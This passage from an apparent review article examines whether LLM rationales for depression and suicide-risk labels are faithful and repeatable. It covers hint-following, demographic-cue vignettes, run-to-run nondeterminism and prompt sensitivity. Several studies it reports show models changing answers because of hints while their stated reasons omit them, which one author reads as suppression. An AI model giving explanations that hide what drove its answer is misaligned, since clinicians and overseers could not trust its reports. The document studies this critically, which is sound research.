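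The figure depends on which cases the researcher counts. If 50 of all 200 rationales mention the note, many only to disagree with it, the result is 25%, but this doesn't measure how often rationales acknowledge the note's influence. The judge in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also scores awareness of a cue whether or not the model followed it. Some labels may also change by chance. If 8 of the 120 labels would have changed on a second run without any note, then roughly 8 of the 30 changes were unrelated to the note, and the true rate would be nearer 6 in 22, or 27%.

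### Wrong hints on medical exam questions

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard collection and biased the prompts, for example by suggesting an answer or by always putting the correct option in the same position in the worked examples. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me*, the biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the biases.

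Afolabi and colleagues tested both kinds of bias on the 100 medical exam questions from their deletion experiment. For the first, they added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
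|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Afolabi and colleagues write that ChatGPT and Gemini "almost never" referred to the hint, but their software detected no mentions at all. The software searches for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it would miss a rationale that just stated that B was known to be correct. The researchers therefore call their figures lower bounds.

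Claude's 51% is a share of all 100 answers, including those in which it resisted the hint. According to the published breakdown, Claude mentioned the hint in 41 of the 80 answers that followed it, which is also 51%. Claude was no more likely to resist the hint when it mentioned it than when it didn't, but a reader who sees the hint cited as a reason can at least discount the answer.

The results for correct hints may be more worrying for clinical use. Correct hints changed 34 answers across the three models, and the software found no mention of a hint in any of the rationales, including Claude's. Young describes a similar asymmetry in Cornish and Rogers (2025), where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps models comment on a hint mainly when it conflicts with the rest of the evidence. If so, a rationale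 is least likely to mention a referral note when the note is right, and the clinician would mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

In the second experiment, Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three worked examples in which the correct option was always B, followed by a new question. When B was wrong, the models chose it for only 1 or 2 of the 100 questions. No rationale mentioned the position of the answer, but that isn't evidence of concealment, because the position had almost no influence on the models' choices. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may resist this bias better than earlier ones, or that the exam questions may be too straightforward to reveal it.

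Gemini, though, was right 80% of the time when the correct answer was B and 97% of the time when it was another option, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Gemini may have leaned away from B, an influence that would not show up in a count of moves towards B.

### Thinking text and answer text

Reasoning models might mention a cue in their long chain of thought or in the answer that follows it. In *Lie to Me*, Young compared the two in 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only moved that answer to the first position. It changed 186 of nearly 6,000 answers, which fits the null result above. The other five hints, which were in words, together changed 10,276 answers.

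Young used two methods to measure whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software searched for phrases that suggest acknowledgement and passed any case without one to a panel of three other models.

| Claim in the prompt | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
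|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor cue. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude was told to look for reasoning that relies on it. A model can write that a professor favours B, work through the question, and conclude that B is correct on the merits, without admitting that the cue decided its answer. The definition above would create the same problem for the referral note, because it would count a rationale as an acknowledgement if it began "The doctor suspects stress" and then argued only from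 the transcript.

By Claude's stricter reading, models least often acknowledged hints that came from their own earlier answers or from expert opinion. These hints also most resemble material in a patient's file, which often opens with an earlier diagnosis or a colleague's view. The resemblance is loose, since Young's questions were about academic subjects and not patients.

Young used a simple keyword search to compare how often the models' thinking text and answer text mentioned the hint. In cases where the hint influenced the answer, the thinking text mentioned it about 87.5% of the time and the answer text about 28.6%. Every model had this gap, but its size varied a lot. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

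If these rates held for a referral note that changed 100 labels, a clinician who read only the answers would find no mention of the note in about 71 cases. A clinician who also read the thinking text would find no mention in about 12. Afolabi and colleagues read only the reasons that the models returned with their answers, so ChatGPT-5 may have mentioned the hints in reasoning they didn't see. GPT-OSS-120B, from the same company, shows this pattern, but that is only suggestive.

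Young interprets the gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation, so some answers may have contained little reasoning. Thinking text also tends to restate the question, so it would contain the keywords even if it didn't acknowledge the hint's influence. I'd expect a smaller gap if the prompt asked for reasons, as most mental-health prompts do, but Afolabi and colleagues did ask for reasons and still found no mentions from two of their three models.

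### Gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation and diagnosis history

In psychiatry, many potential cues are ordinary facts about the patient. Researchers test these cues by changing one detail in a vignette, a short case description, and keeping the rest the same.

The largest recent example is by McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. They gave 1,152 vignettes to ten model configurations. Half described unmistakable anorexia nervosa, and the models diagnosed it almost every time. The other half used vaguer language, such as a "noticeable" loss of weight, and there the opening line about the patient had large effects. Compared with White patients, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.09 times as high for Black patients and 9.57 times as high for Latine patients with word-for-word identical symptoms. (These are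 ratios of odds, not of probabilities. An odds ratio of 6.09 would raise a 50% chance to about 86%.)

Female patients had lower odds of an anorexia diagnosis than male patients (0.43), contrary to the stereotype that anorexia is a girls' illness. A clinician therefore couldn't correct for the bias by assuming that models share the usual human prejudices. McCalla and colleagues say their design shows that the demographic detail caused the difference but not why the model responded to it. Their planned analyses cover the diagnoses and how much the models agreed, but not whether any explanation gave the patient's ethnicity or gender as a reason.

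*Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarises work by Bouguettaya and colleagues, who found that stating or implying a patient's race in psychiatric vignettes left diagnoses mostly the same but often changed treatment recommendations for African American patients. A study that compared only diagnoses would have missed most of the influence of race.

In *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health*, Schnepper, Roemmel and colleagues (2025) rewrote 30 published eating-disorder cases to vary the patient's gender and sexual orientation. Each patient was a man or a woman living with a male or female partner, and ChatGPT-4 filled in two questionnaires for each version. The partner's gender made no detectable difference. The patient's gender affected the score for mental quality of life, which averaged 12.8 for men and 15.1 for women, but not the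 score for eating-disorder symptoms. The evidence for the quality-of-life effect is weak, because its p-value was 0.04 and it was one of several tests. The prompt asked only for a table of numbers, so there was no rationale in which ChatGPT-4 could have disclosed an effect of either cue.

Diagnosis history is different because past depression is a real risk factor and should influence the answer. Shinan-Altman, Elyoseph and Levkovich (2024), in *The impact of history of depression and access to weapons*, described a 37-year-old who felt worthless after a breakup, and varied one line on whether the person had a history of major depression. The history raised all four of ChatGPT-4's suicide-risk ratings and three of ChatGPT-3.5's, while the person's gender made no difference. A rationale that explained the higher rating only by the breakup would be unfaithful, but the study analysed only the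 ratings.

The form of a cue can matter as much as its content. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) gave GPT-4o sentences describing symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had it match each one to "women", "men" or the irrelevant word "basketball". With these explicit words, GPT-4o generally associated the symptoms with women more often than a clinical sample would justify. When the researchers used first names such as Kristin and Shawn instead, the results ranged from nearly even to close to the clinical figures. They suggest that explicit gender words may trigger the model's training against bias, which then overcorrects. The test went from symptoms to gender rather than from gender to a diagnosis, and it didn't record rationales. Still, the results suggest that a cue such as "the patient is a woman" may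 not affect a model in the same way as the names and pronouns in a real transcript.

One study in general medicine did collect explanations. In *Beyond Accuracy* (a different paper from the one of that title on suicidal thoughts described earlier), Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a line such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" to the start of 150 exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of answers differed from those given without the line. Some of these differences may reflect confusion rather than bias, because the default age of 45 sometimes contradicted the case, for instance when the patient was a newborn. The researchers compared the explanations and had another model flag stereotypes in them. They didn't count how often an explanation named race or sex as a reason for the changed answer, and they say they don't report a faithfulness score.

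### Stigmatising language in the reasoning

Prejudice can also show up openly in a model's reasoning. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models vignettes about people with conditions such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and alcohol dependence. They asked, among other things, whether the model would be willing to have the person as a friend or as a relative by marriage. Two clinical psychologists helped define categories of stigma, such as assuming that someone is dangerous or incompetent, and Claude Opus 4.5 tagged the models' reasoning with these categories.

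The reasoning contained far more stigma than the answers did. One model said it was "probably willing" to have a woman with symptoms of depression marry into the family because her condition was treatable. The answer sounds accepting, but the reason implies that someone with a chronic condition might not be welcome. Models also treated a man's everyday worries and occasional bad sleep as signs of mental illness, especially when the prompt told them to act as a therapist. That tendency could cause false positives in a system that labels posts as depressed or not.

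Sankar and colleagues did not test whether the reasoning disclosed an influence on the answer. They found that the race and gender of the person in the vignette did not significantly affect responses, and they didn't alter the stigmatising statements to see whether the answers would change. Prejudiced language in the reasoning may therefore reveal a prejudice that shaped the answer, or it may have had no effect. The tags also need some caution because Claude Opus 4.5, which assigned them, was one of the eight models under test. It received far fewer tags than the other models in the main comparison for the vignette about everyday worries (18 against 40 to 58). Two clinicians reviewed the tags for 30 examples and mostly agreed with them, but that is a small sample for detecting whether a model tags its own writing more leniently.

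### Whether an artificial hint tells us about ordinary cases

One objection to these tests is that they have little bearing on everyday use, because no patient's transcript contains the line "the correct answer is B". Models learn to follow instructions, and may treat such a line as something the user wants them to accept. Afolabi and colleagues concede that compliance with an explicit hint may be unsurprising. A model that fails to mention a hint might still accurately report the symptoms it uses when there is no hint.

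Acknowledgement rates can also vary widely between similar experiments. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints that influenced it, while Young found a rate of 74.8% for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Given this variation, there is no good way to predict how often a model would acknowledge the influence of a referral note in a depression interview.

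The main argument for planting a cue is that ordinary cases rarely reveal what caused a label. In the 555 interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 Mini's depression labels were right for 91% of men and 82% of women. The model may have treated the two groups differently. But the men and women also gave different interviews, and if depression was more common among the women, a model that tends to miss it would be less accurate for them even if it treated both groups alike. Nobody can say whether a rationale should have mentioned gender without knowing whether gender affected the label. Planting a cue is one of the few designs that can identify a cause. If a researcher adds a cue to an otherwise identical text and the label changes more often than it does when the model reruns the original, the cue caused the extra changes.

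Zaman and Srivastava might still say that a rationale that doesn't mention the cue is incomplete rather than false. Comparing the two rationales for the same patient can help settle this. In the referral example, the interview stayed the same, but once the note was added, the model stopped citing early waking and low mood and wrote about deadlines instead. If the rationale had only left out the note, it would have cited the same symptoms and weighed them differently. When the cited evidence changes to fit the cue, the rationale looks more like a justification of the new label.

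I think the objection is right that the percentages from exam questions shouldn't be applied to psychiatric labels, but wrong about the method. The exam results do show that current models can change their answers because of something in the prompt and then give reasons that leave it out. The cues in those hint studies are unrealistic, but it would not be hard to ask for rationales in the vignette studies, which have realistic cues and mostly lack rationales. For example, a researcher could run McCalla and colleagues' matched vignettes a few times, ask the model for its reasons, and count how often they mention the patient's ethnicity when it has changed the diagnosis.

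## Asking the same model the same question again

Deletion tests and planted cues both need a baseline, because some labels change even when the text doesn't. That baseline matters more directly to clinicians. If a model labels the same transcript "high risk" today and "low risk" tomorrow, they can't rely on either label, however good the reasons look.

### Why identical prompts give different outputs

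At each step an LLM calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token. The software turns these scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, $T$, and then draws a token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model gives "depressed" a probability of 0.70 and "not depressed" 0.30 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.84 and 0.16. At 0, the software takes the most probable token instead of sampling, so the label should be "depressed" every time. The same would happen if the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, so a perfectly repeatable label at temperature 0 can come from a near tie.

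In practice, outputs vary even at temperature 0. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 gives 1,230 from left to right, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,240 if we add the two 4s first. LLM services process users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A patient's result can therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is.

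In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 texts were identical, though generation was slower. Fixing the random seed would not have had this effect because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed determines the random draws used in sampling but does not control the rounding.

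Small differences between runs can grow over a long chain of thought. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with about 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, which writes much shorter answers. In one case, two outputs diverged where the words "have" and "know" had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

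Labels produced without any reasoning vary much less when the same prompt is rerun. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, calculated depression scores directly from the probabilities of the possible answers, without random sampling or written reasoning. Rerunning the same prompts changed 1 of 500 screening decisions.

### Measuring whether scores and reasons repeat

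For scores, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation. In its simplest form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}$$

If the standard deviation is 4 points between patients and 1 point between repeated scores for the same patient, the ICC is 16/17, or 0.94. If the same model scores a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between patients, the ICC falls to 0.69. The ICC therefore depends on the patients as well as the model. The version used most often for repeated runs is also unaffected by constant shifts, so if two runs differed only in that one gave every patient two extra points, the ICC would still be 1.

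A model can change many labels between runs and still have a high ICC, because the ICC penalizes small differences less than large ones. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (2026), LLMs graded written summaries of clinical cases five times. The ICC was at least 0.88 for every model and prompt, but Fleiss's kappa for agreement within each model ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Small differences matter most near a cut-off. When LLMs invented patients for *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), two identical requests produced PHQ-8 totals that differed by less than 2 points on average but fell into different severity bands about a third of the time.

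For cited evidence, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the model cites "lonely", "worried", "can't sleep" and "erm" in one run, and "lonely", "worried", "miss my family" and "on edge" in the next, the lists share two of six distinct keywords, an overlap of 0.33. That looks low given that half of each list matches. The overlap would still be 0.33 if the second list had "not sleeping" instead of "on edge", unless the researcher treated that phrase as equivalent to "can't sleep".

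### Three runs on 111 recordings

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues used both measures in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* Their 111 participants, recruited in Scotland during the Covid-19 lockdown, spoke for one or two minutes about their daily lives. The same day, they completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which gives separate scores from 0 to 21 for anxiety and depression.

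Three open models estimated both scores from transcripts and listed the keywords that had "influenced each prediction". A person typed one transcript of each recording, and three sizes of the speech recogniser Whisper each produced another, with word error rates of 8.6%, 9.3% and 10.1%. Each model processed every transcript three times at a temperature of about 0.7. The last two columns of the table show the anxiety and depression results, in that order, for the human transcripts.

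| Model | ICC over three runs | Keywords found in the transcript | Correlation with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.89 to 0.93 on all transcripts | 93.0%, 94.3% | 0.47, 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.95 to 0.96 on all transcripts | 94.3%, 94.6% | 0.48, 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75, 0.82 on human transcripts; 0.36, 0.38 on the least accurate automatic ones | 77.4%, 80.8% | 0.45, 0.48 |

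Phi-4 and Gemma gave nearly the same scores each time, whichever transcript they read. Llama was less stable on the human transcripts and very unstable on those with a 10.1% error rate. Its groundedness was lower partly because it often gave clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of quoting the speaker. Such a label may be a fair summary, but a text search would not find it in the transcript.

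Loweimi and colleagues suggest that transcription errors amplify Llama's randomness. They also report systematic differences between its three runs on the worst transcripts (p = 0.04 for anxiety and 0.03 for depression), although independent runs with identical settings have no reason to differ systematically. With 24 such tests in the study, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance, but a technical fault in one run could also produce this pattern and lower the ICC. More runs would help to distinguish these explanations. Llama was also inconsistent in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* (2026), which is not about health. Its ICC for repeated ratings there was 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the median model.

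The remedy that Loweimi and colleagues recommend is to average three runs. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of $k$ runs:

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

For Llama's worst result, averaging three runs would raise the ICC from 0.36 to about 0.63, and reaching 0.90 would take 17 runs. A more stable model would need far fewer runs to reach the same reliability.

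A more stable model isn't necessarily more accurate, though. On the human transcripts, Gemma's scores varied far less than Llama's when the same question was repeated, but its average scores tracked the questionnaires barely better.

### Similar scores with different evidence

The study's main finding is that the models' scores agreed much more than the keywords given as evidence for them. On the human transcripts, Phi-4's and Gemma's scores correlated at 0.87 for anxiety and 0.84 for depression. Average keyword overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that presenting a single model's keywords as "the reason for this score" would make the reasoning look more certain than it is.

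They describe the difference as a gap of 0.5 to 0.7, but a correlation and a Jaccard overlap are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other doesn't mean much. We would also expect low overlap if a transcript contained many valid clues and each model listed only a few. Suppose there are 20 clues, both models use all of them, and each lists 5 at random. The two lists would have an average overlap of about 0.15, in the middle of the observed range, even though every cited clue affected the score.

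The models could also give different reasons because they rely on different evidence. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, study cases in which many models perform equally well on the same data using different strategies. Phi-4 might rely on hesitations and Gemma on statements about loneliness, and anxious speakers might tend to produce both. The two models would then rank people similarly while faithfully citing different evidence. For these reasons, disagreement between models can't show that any of their keywords are unfaithful.

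A model's disagreement with itself is more informative, because the model and the transcript stay the same. Across the three runs, a model's own keyword lists overlapped by 0.41 to 0.67 for anxiety and 0.21 to 0.62 for depression. Gemma was the most stable and Llama the least. Phi-4's depression scores were nearly the same each time (an ICC of about 0.9), but its keywords for them overlapped by only 0.38. Either the score depends on many words and each list includes only some of them, or the score comes from a general impression and the model generates suitable words afterwards. The second explanation is possible because the prompt asked for keywords in its last step, after the scores.

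The short transcripts also make the sampling explanation less likely. They averaged 152 words, and a minute or two of talk about lockdown probably doesn't contain 20 separate signs of depression. Even if it did, and every entry were true, a list of five that changes from run to run would be a poor guide to what mattered most.

Removing the cited words would help to decide between these explanations. Something similar happened in the Whisper transcripts, because Whisper tends to leave out hesitations, and "erm" was the keyword Phi-4 cited most for anxiety. Loweimi and colleagues think Phi-4 had given the hesitations too much weight, since its correlation with the anxiety questionnaire rose from 0.469 on human transcripts to 0.503 on those from the smallest Whisper model. But the correlation fell to 0.430 on transcripts from the largest Whisper model, which also left out hesitations. Whisper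 made other errors too, so deleting only the "erm"s from the human transcripts would be a much better test.

### Thirty runs on crisis-line transcripts

In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) repeated each question far more often. They used 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis text line for young people. All the users were female and at least 14 years old, with 25 at each of four risk levels. Four trained raters from the service's suicide-prevention unit scored each history on a 16-item scale of suicide risk factors.

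The researchers gave the same items to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, at three temperatures and with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, the few-shot prompt added examples, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. With 30 repetitions, this came to 4,320 ratings per history. The table shows agreement among the 30 runs (Krippendorff's alpha) as the temperature rises from 0 to 1.

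| Risk level | Chain of thought | Few-shot | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.97 → 0.61 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.96 → 0.77 |
| Moderate | 0.98 → 0.27 | 0.97 → 0.55 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| High | 0.94 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.49 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Very high | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.97 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Most values at temperature 0 are slightly below 1. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences that affect which of Mixtral's internal sub-networks process a token. As the temperature rose, chain-of-thought labels usually became the least repeatable, probably because the model sampled many tokens at random before each answer. Prompting for reasons that a clinician can read may therefore make the label less stable.

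The zero-shot prompt produced the most repeatable result in the table, but also one of the worst. At every temperature, all 30 runs agreed about which users were at very high risk, but they identified only about 6% of the users whom experts had placed at that level, or one or two of the 25. This may be partly because Mixtral saw only the five passages that a search tool ranked as most relevant, while users at very high risk had typically sent several hundred messages. If the search missed a message about a suicide plan, all 30 runs would miss it too.

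An earlier preprint of the study, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, lists agreement for every item at temperature 0. (Some values differ from the published article.) These are the figures for seven items with the zero-shot prompt:

| Item | Among the four experts | Among the 30 runs | Between the model and the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing voices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
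| Suicidal ideation | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Previous suicide attempts | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Suicide plan | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Depression | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| Hopelessness | 0.62 | 0.96 | -0.07 |
| Social withdrawal | 0.92 | 0.98 | -0.52 |

The model's repeated answers were consistent on every item, but they matched the experts' answers mainly on concrete facts. On social withdrawal, its majority answer was "yes" for 97% of the users whom the experts considered withdrawn and for 95% of the others. The answer is therefore highly repeatable but gives almost no information about whether a user is withdrawn.

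The values in the last column are statistically corrected, which makes their absolute size hard to interpret. For very high risk with the zero-shot prompt, the published article gives a corrected agreement of 0.75, even though the model missed about 94% of the users at that risk level. The sensitivity and specificity in the same article imply an ordinary kappa of about 0.09.

Thomas and colleagues also compare agreement among the runs with agreement among the experts, which was 0.63 to 0.91 for the four risk levels. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because 30 runs of Mixtral are more like one clinician rereading a file 30 times than like a panel of colleagues. Different models agree with each other less than one model agrees with itself. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), where LLMs judged chatbots' replies to suicidal users, each model's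 agreement with itself over five runs was between 0.92 and 0.98, but agreement among the four models was 0.78.

The chain-of-thought rationales had faults that these figures don't measure. One Mixtral rationale included the patient's confirmation of a suicide plan but concluded that there was no explicit suicidal ideation. Another required a plan or intent before counting intense suicidal thoughts as ideation, while the rationale for a similar chat under the same settings required only the thoughts. A clinician who saw only one of these rationales could not tell that the criterion changed between outputs.

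### Voting over several chains of thought

A common response to unstable output is to run the model several times and take the most frequent label. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed this for chains of thought, and it made answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions more accurate. The model generates $m$ pairs of a chain $c_i$ and a label $y_i$, and the vote is

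$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y], \qquad (c_i, y_i) \sim M(\cdot \mid x).$$

Suppose a model labels a post "depressed" in 70% of runs and "not depressed" in the rest. A vote over five independent runs returns "depressed" if at least three of them do:

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

The vote therefore returns the model's usual label about 84% of the time. Two single runs would agree 58% of the time, and two separate votes would agree 73% of the time. With 25 runs per vote, the vote would return the usual label about 98% of the time.

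The chains $c_i$ don't appear in the sum, so the vote depends on them only through their labels. Suppose three of the five runs return "depressed". One chain cites poor sleep, another lost enjoyment, and the third a remark about feeling like a burden. The other two runs return "not depressed" because the poster still sees friends. Each chain may be faithful to its own run, but none explains the final label, which is "depressed" because the count was three to two. A clinician shown only one of the three "depressed" chains wouldn't know that the other chains gave different reasons or that two runs returned "not depressed".

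The model's probabilities are little help in choosing which chain to show. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability of its chain and answer, adjusted for length, and got almost the same accuracy as with a simple count, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its different outputs. Asking the model to summarize the winning chains would only add a sixth rationale, written after the label.

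Reporting the count and whatever the chains have in common would be more honest. Keywords that recur across runs are better candidates for the real reasons, as Loweimi and colleagues suggest, although repetition can't expose a cue that every chain omits. The chains also won't always show why the answers differed. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared chains of thought on general-knowledge questions where changing the prompt had reversed a model's answer. The chains behind opposite answers were 96% as similar as those behind matching answers, and in one example both contained the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

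Voting makes the model return its usual label more often, whether or not that label is right. If the poster in the example isn't depressed, a single run has a 30% chance of returning the correct label, but a vote over five runs has a 16% chance. Voting can also hide how unstable the individual runs are. Thomas and colleagues used votes over 30 runs to measure accuracy. For moderate risk with chain-of-thought prompts, agreement among the runs fell from 0.98 to 0.27 as the temperature rose, while the balanced accuracy of the voted label fell only from 0.53 to 0.49, where 0.50 is chance.

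Repeatability still gives some information about accuracy. Lin compared hundreds of combinations of model, prompt and scoring method. Those whose scores would agree more closely between two random runs also tended to separate depressed from non-depressed participants better (a correlation of 0.76). The consistency of a model's ratings across symptoms was not related to how well it separated the two groups. A clinic choosing a system can therefore treat disagreement between runs as a useful warning, but it would have had no such warning about Mixtral's zero-shot prompt, which missed the same users at very high risk in all 30 runs.

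## Changing the prompt, the answer format or the model

Repeating a question does not change the prompt, the answer format or the model. Another reasonable choice of any of these might have given the patient a different label. Even when a set-up returns the same answer in every run, that answer may still depend on an arbitrary choice of words.

### Severity words in the prompt

In 2023, Yang and colleagues varied one adjective in their question to ChatGPT, asking whether the poster was likely to suffer from "any", "some" or "very severe" depression or stress. The posts and reference labels stayed the same. The table shows weighted F1 out of 100.

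| Adjective | Depression (Reddit) | Depression (Twitter) | Stress (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 82.4 | 56.3 | 53.1 |
| some | 74.4 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| very severe | 78.7 | 47.6 | 71.8 |

Of the three adjectives tried in the prompt, "very severe" gave the best score for stress, by almost 19 points, and the worst for depression on Twitter, by almost 9. Ji and colleagues reported no discernible pattern in how the scores changed. The main comparison with older classifiers used the "very severe" stress score of 71.8, which put ChatGPT ten points behind MentalRoBERTa. Either of the other adjectives would have put it about 30 points behind.

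Some of this variation is reasonable, because the adjective changes the question. A mildly stressed poster should get a "yes" for "any stress" and a "no" for "very severe stress". If ChatGPT finds a little stress in almost every post, the stricter wording would remove many false positives. That doesn't easily explain the Reddit depression scores, which were lower with "some" than with either the looser or the stricter wording. The explanation is also hard to check because F1 doesn't show how many posts the model flagged.

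Adding examples written by experts narrowed the gap between the best and worst adjectives for stress from 21 to 13 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples give the model a reference point for a subjective judgment.

### 880 ways to score an interview

Lin varied many more choices and ran every combination on the same 189 interviews. An animated virtual interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, had talked with adults who had already completed the PHQ-8. The choices were:

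- 11 open models with 1 to 21 billion parameters
- the participant's words alone, or the whole conversation
- five instructions, such as completing the questionnaire on the participant's behalf, rating as an experienced psychiatrist, or counting only symptoms the participant explicitly reported
- a rating for each of the eight symptoms (as digits, as letters from A to D, or as the same letters in reverse order), or one overall total
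- two ways of turning the model's answer probabilities into a score

The overall total used only one answer format, so the number of combinations is

$$11 \times 2 \times (5 \times 3 \times 2 + 5 \times 2) = 880.$$

Lin calls each combination a rater. A rater flags a participant if it gives them a score of 10 or more, the usual PHQ-8 cut-off. If a share $\pi$ of the raters flag someone, two raters picked at random disagree about that person with probability of about $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Half of the raters flagged one participant whose PHQ-8 total was 5, which indicates mild symptoms, so two random raters would disagree about this person half the time.

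No participant received the same classification from all 880 raters. Two raters disagreed 44% of the time on average across participants, and 40% of the time among the 540 raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, a common standard for acceptable accuracy.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a sensible cut-off, however, and some of those 540 raters flagged nearly everyone. In Lin's analysis, the 75 raters whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity all reached 0.70 disagreed on only 12% of participants, but a clinic would need questionnaire results from its own patients to identify such raters. Among 44 raters that Lin chose for their conventional set-up, without regard to accuracy, disagreement was 31%.

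### How much of the score comes from the patient

Suppose model A gives two patients scores of 6 and 9, and model B gives the same patients 14 and 17. The patients differ by 3 points under either model, while the models differ by 8 points on each patient. About 88% of the variance in these four scores comes from the choice of model and 12% from the patients. Both models rank the second patient as more depressed, but A flags neither patient and B flags both.

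Lin did this calculation for the 330 raters that summed eight symptom ratings by the more detailed scoring method. Model choice explained 30.0% of the variance, and stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Another 15.8% came from changes in answer format affecting some models more than others. The participants' share rises to 31% if it includes every interaction that involves them, such as one model rating a particular person as more depressed than the other models do.

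These percentages depend on which models were included. The smallest, a 1-billion-parameter Llama, typically flagged 99% of participants, and few clinics would choose it. When Lin left out one developer's models at a time, model choice still explained 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variance as the participants did. Larger models ranked people better, but Qwen2.5 14B, which had the highest typical AUC (0.85), flagged from 1% to 82% of participants depending on the other choices.

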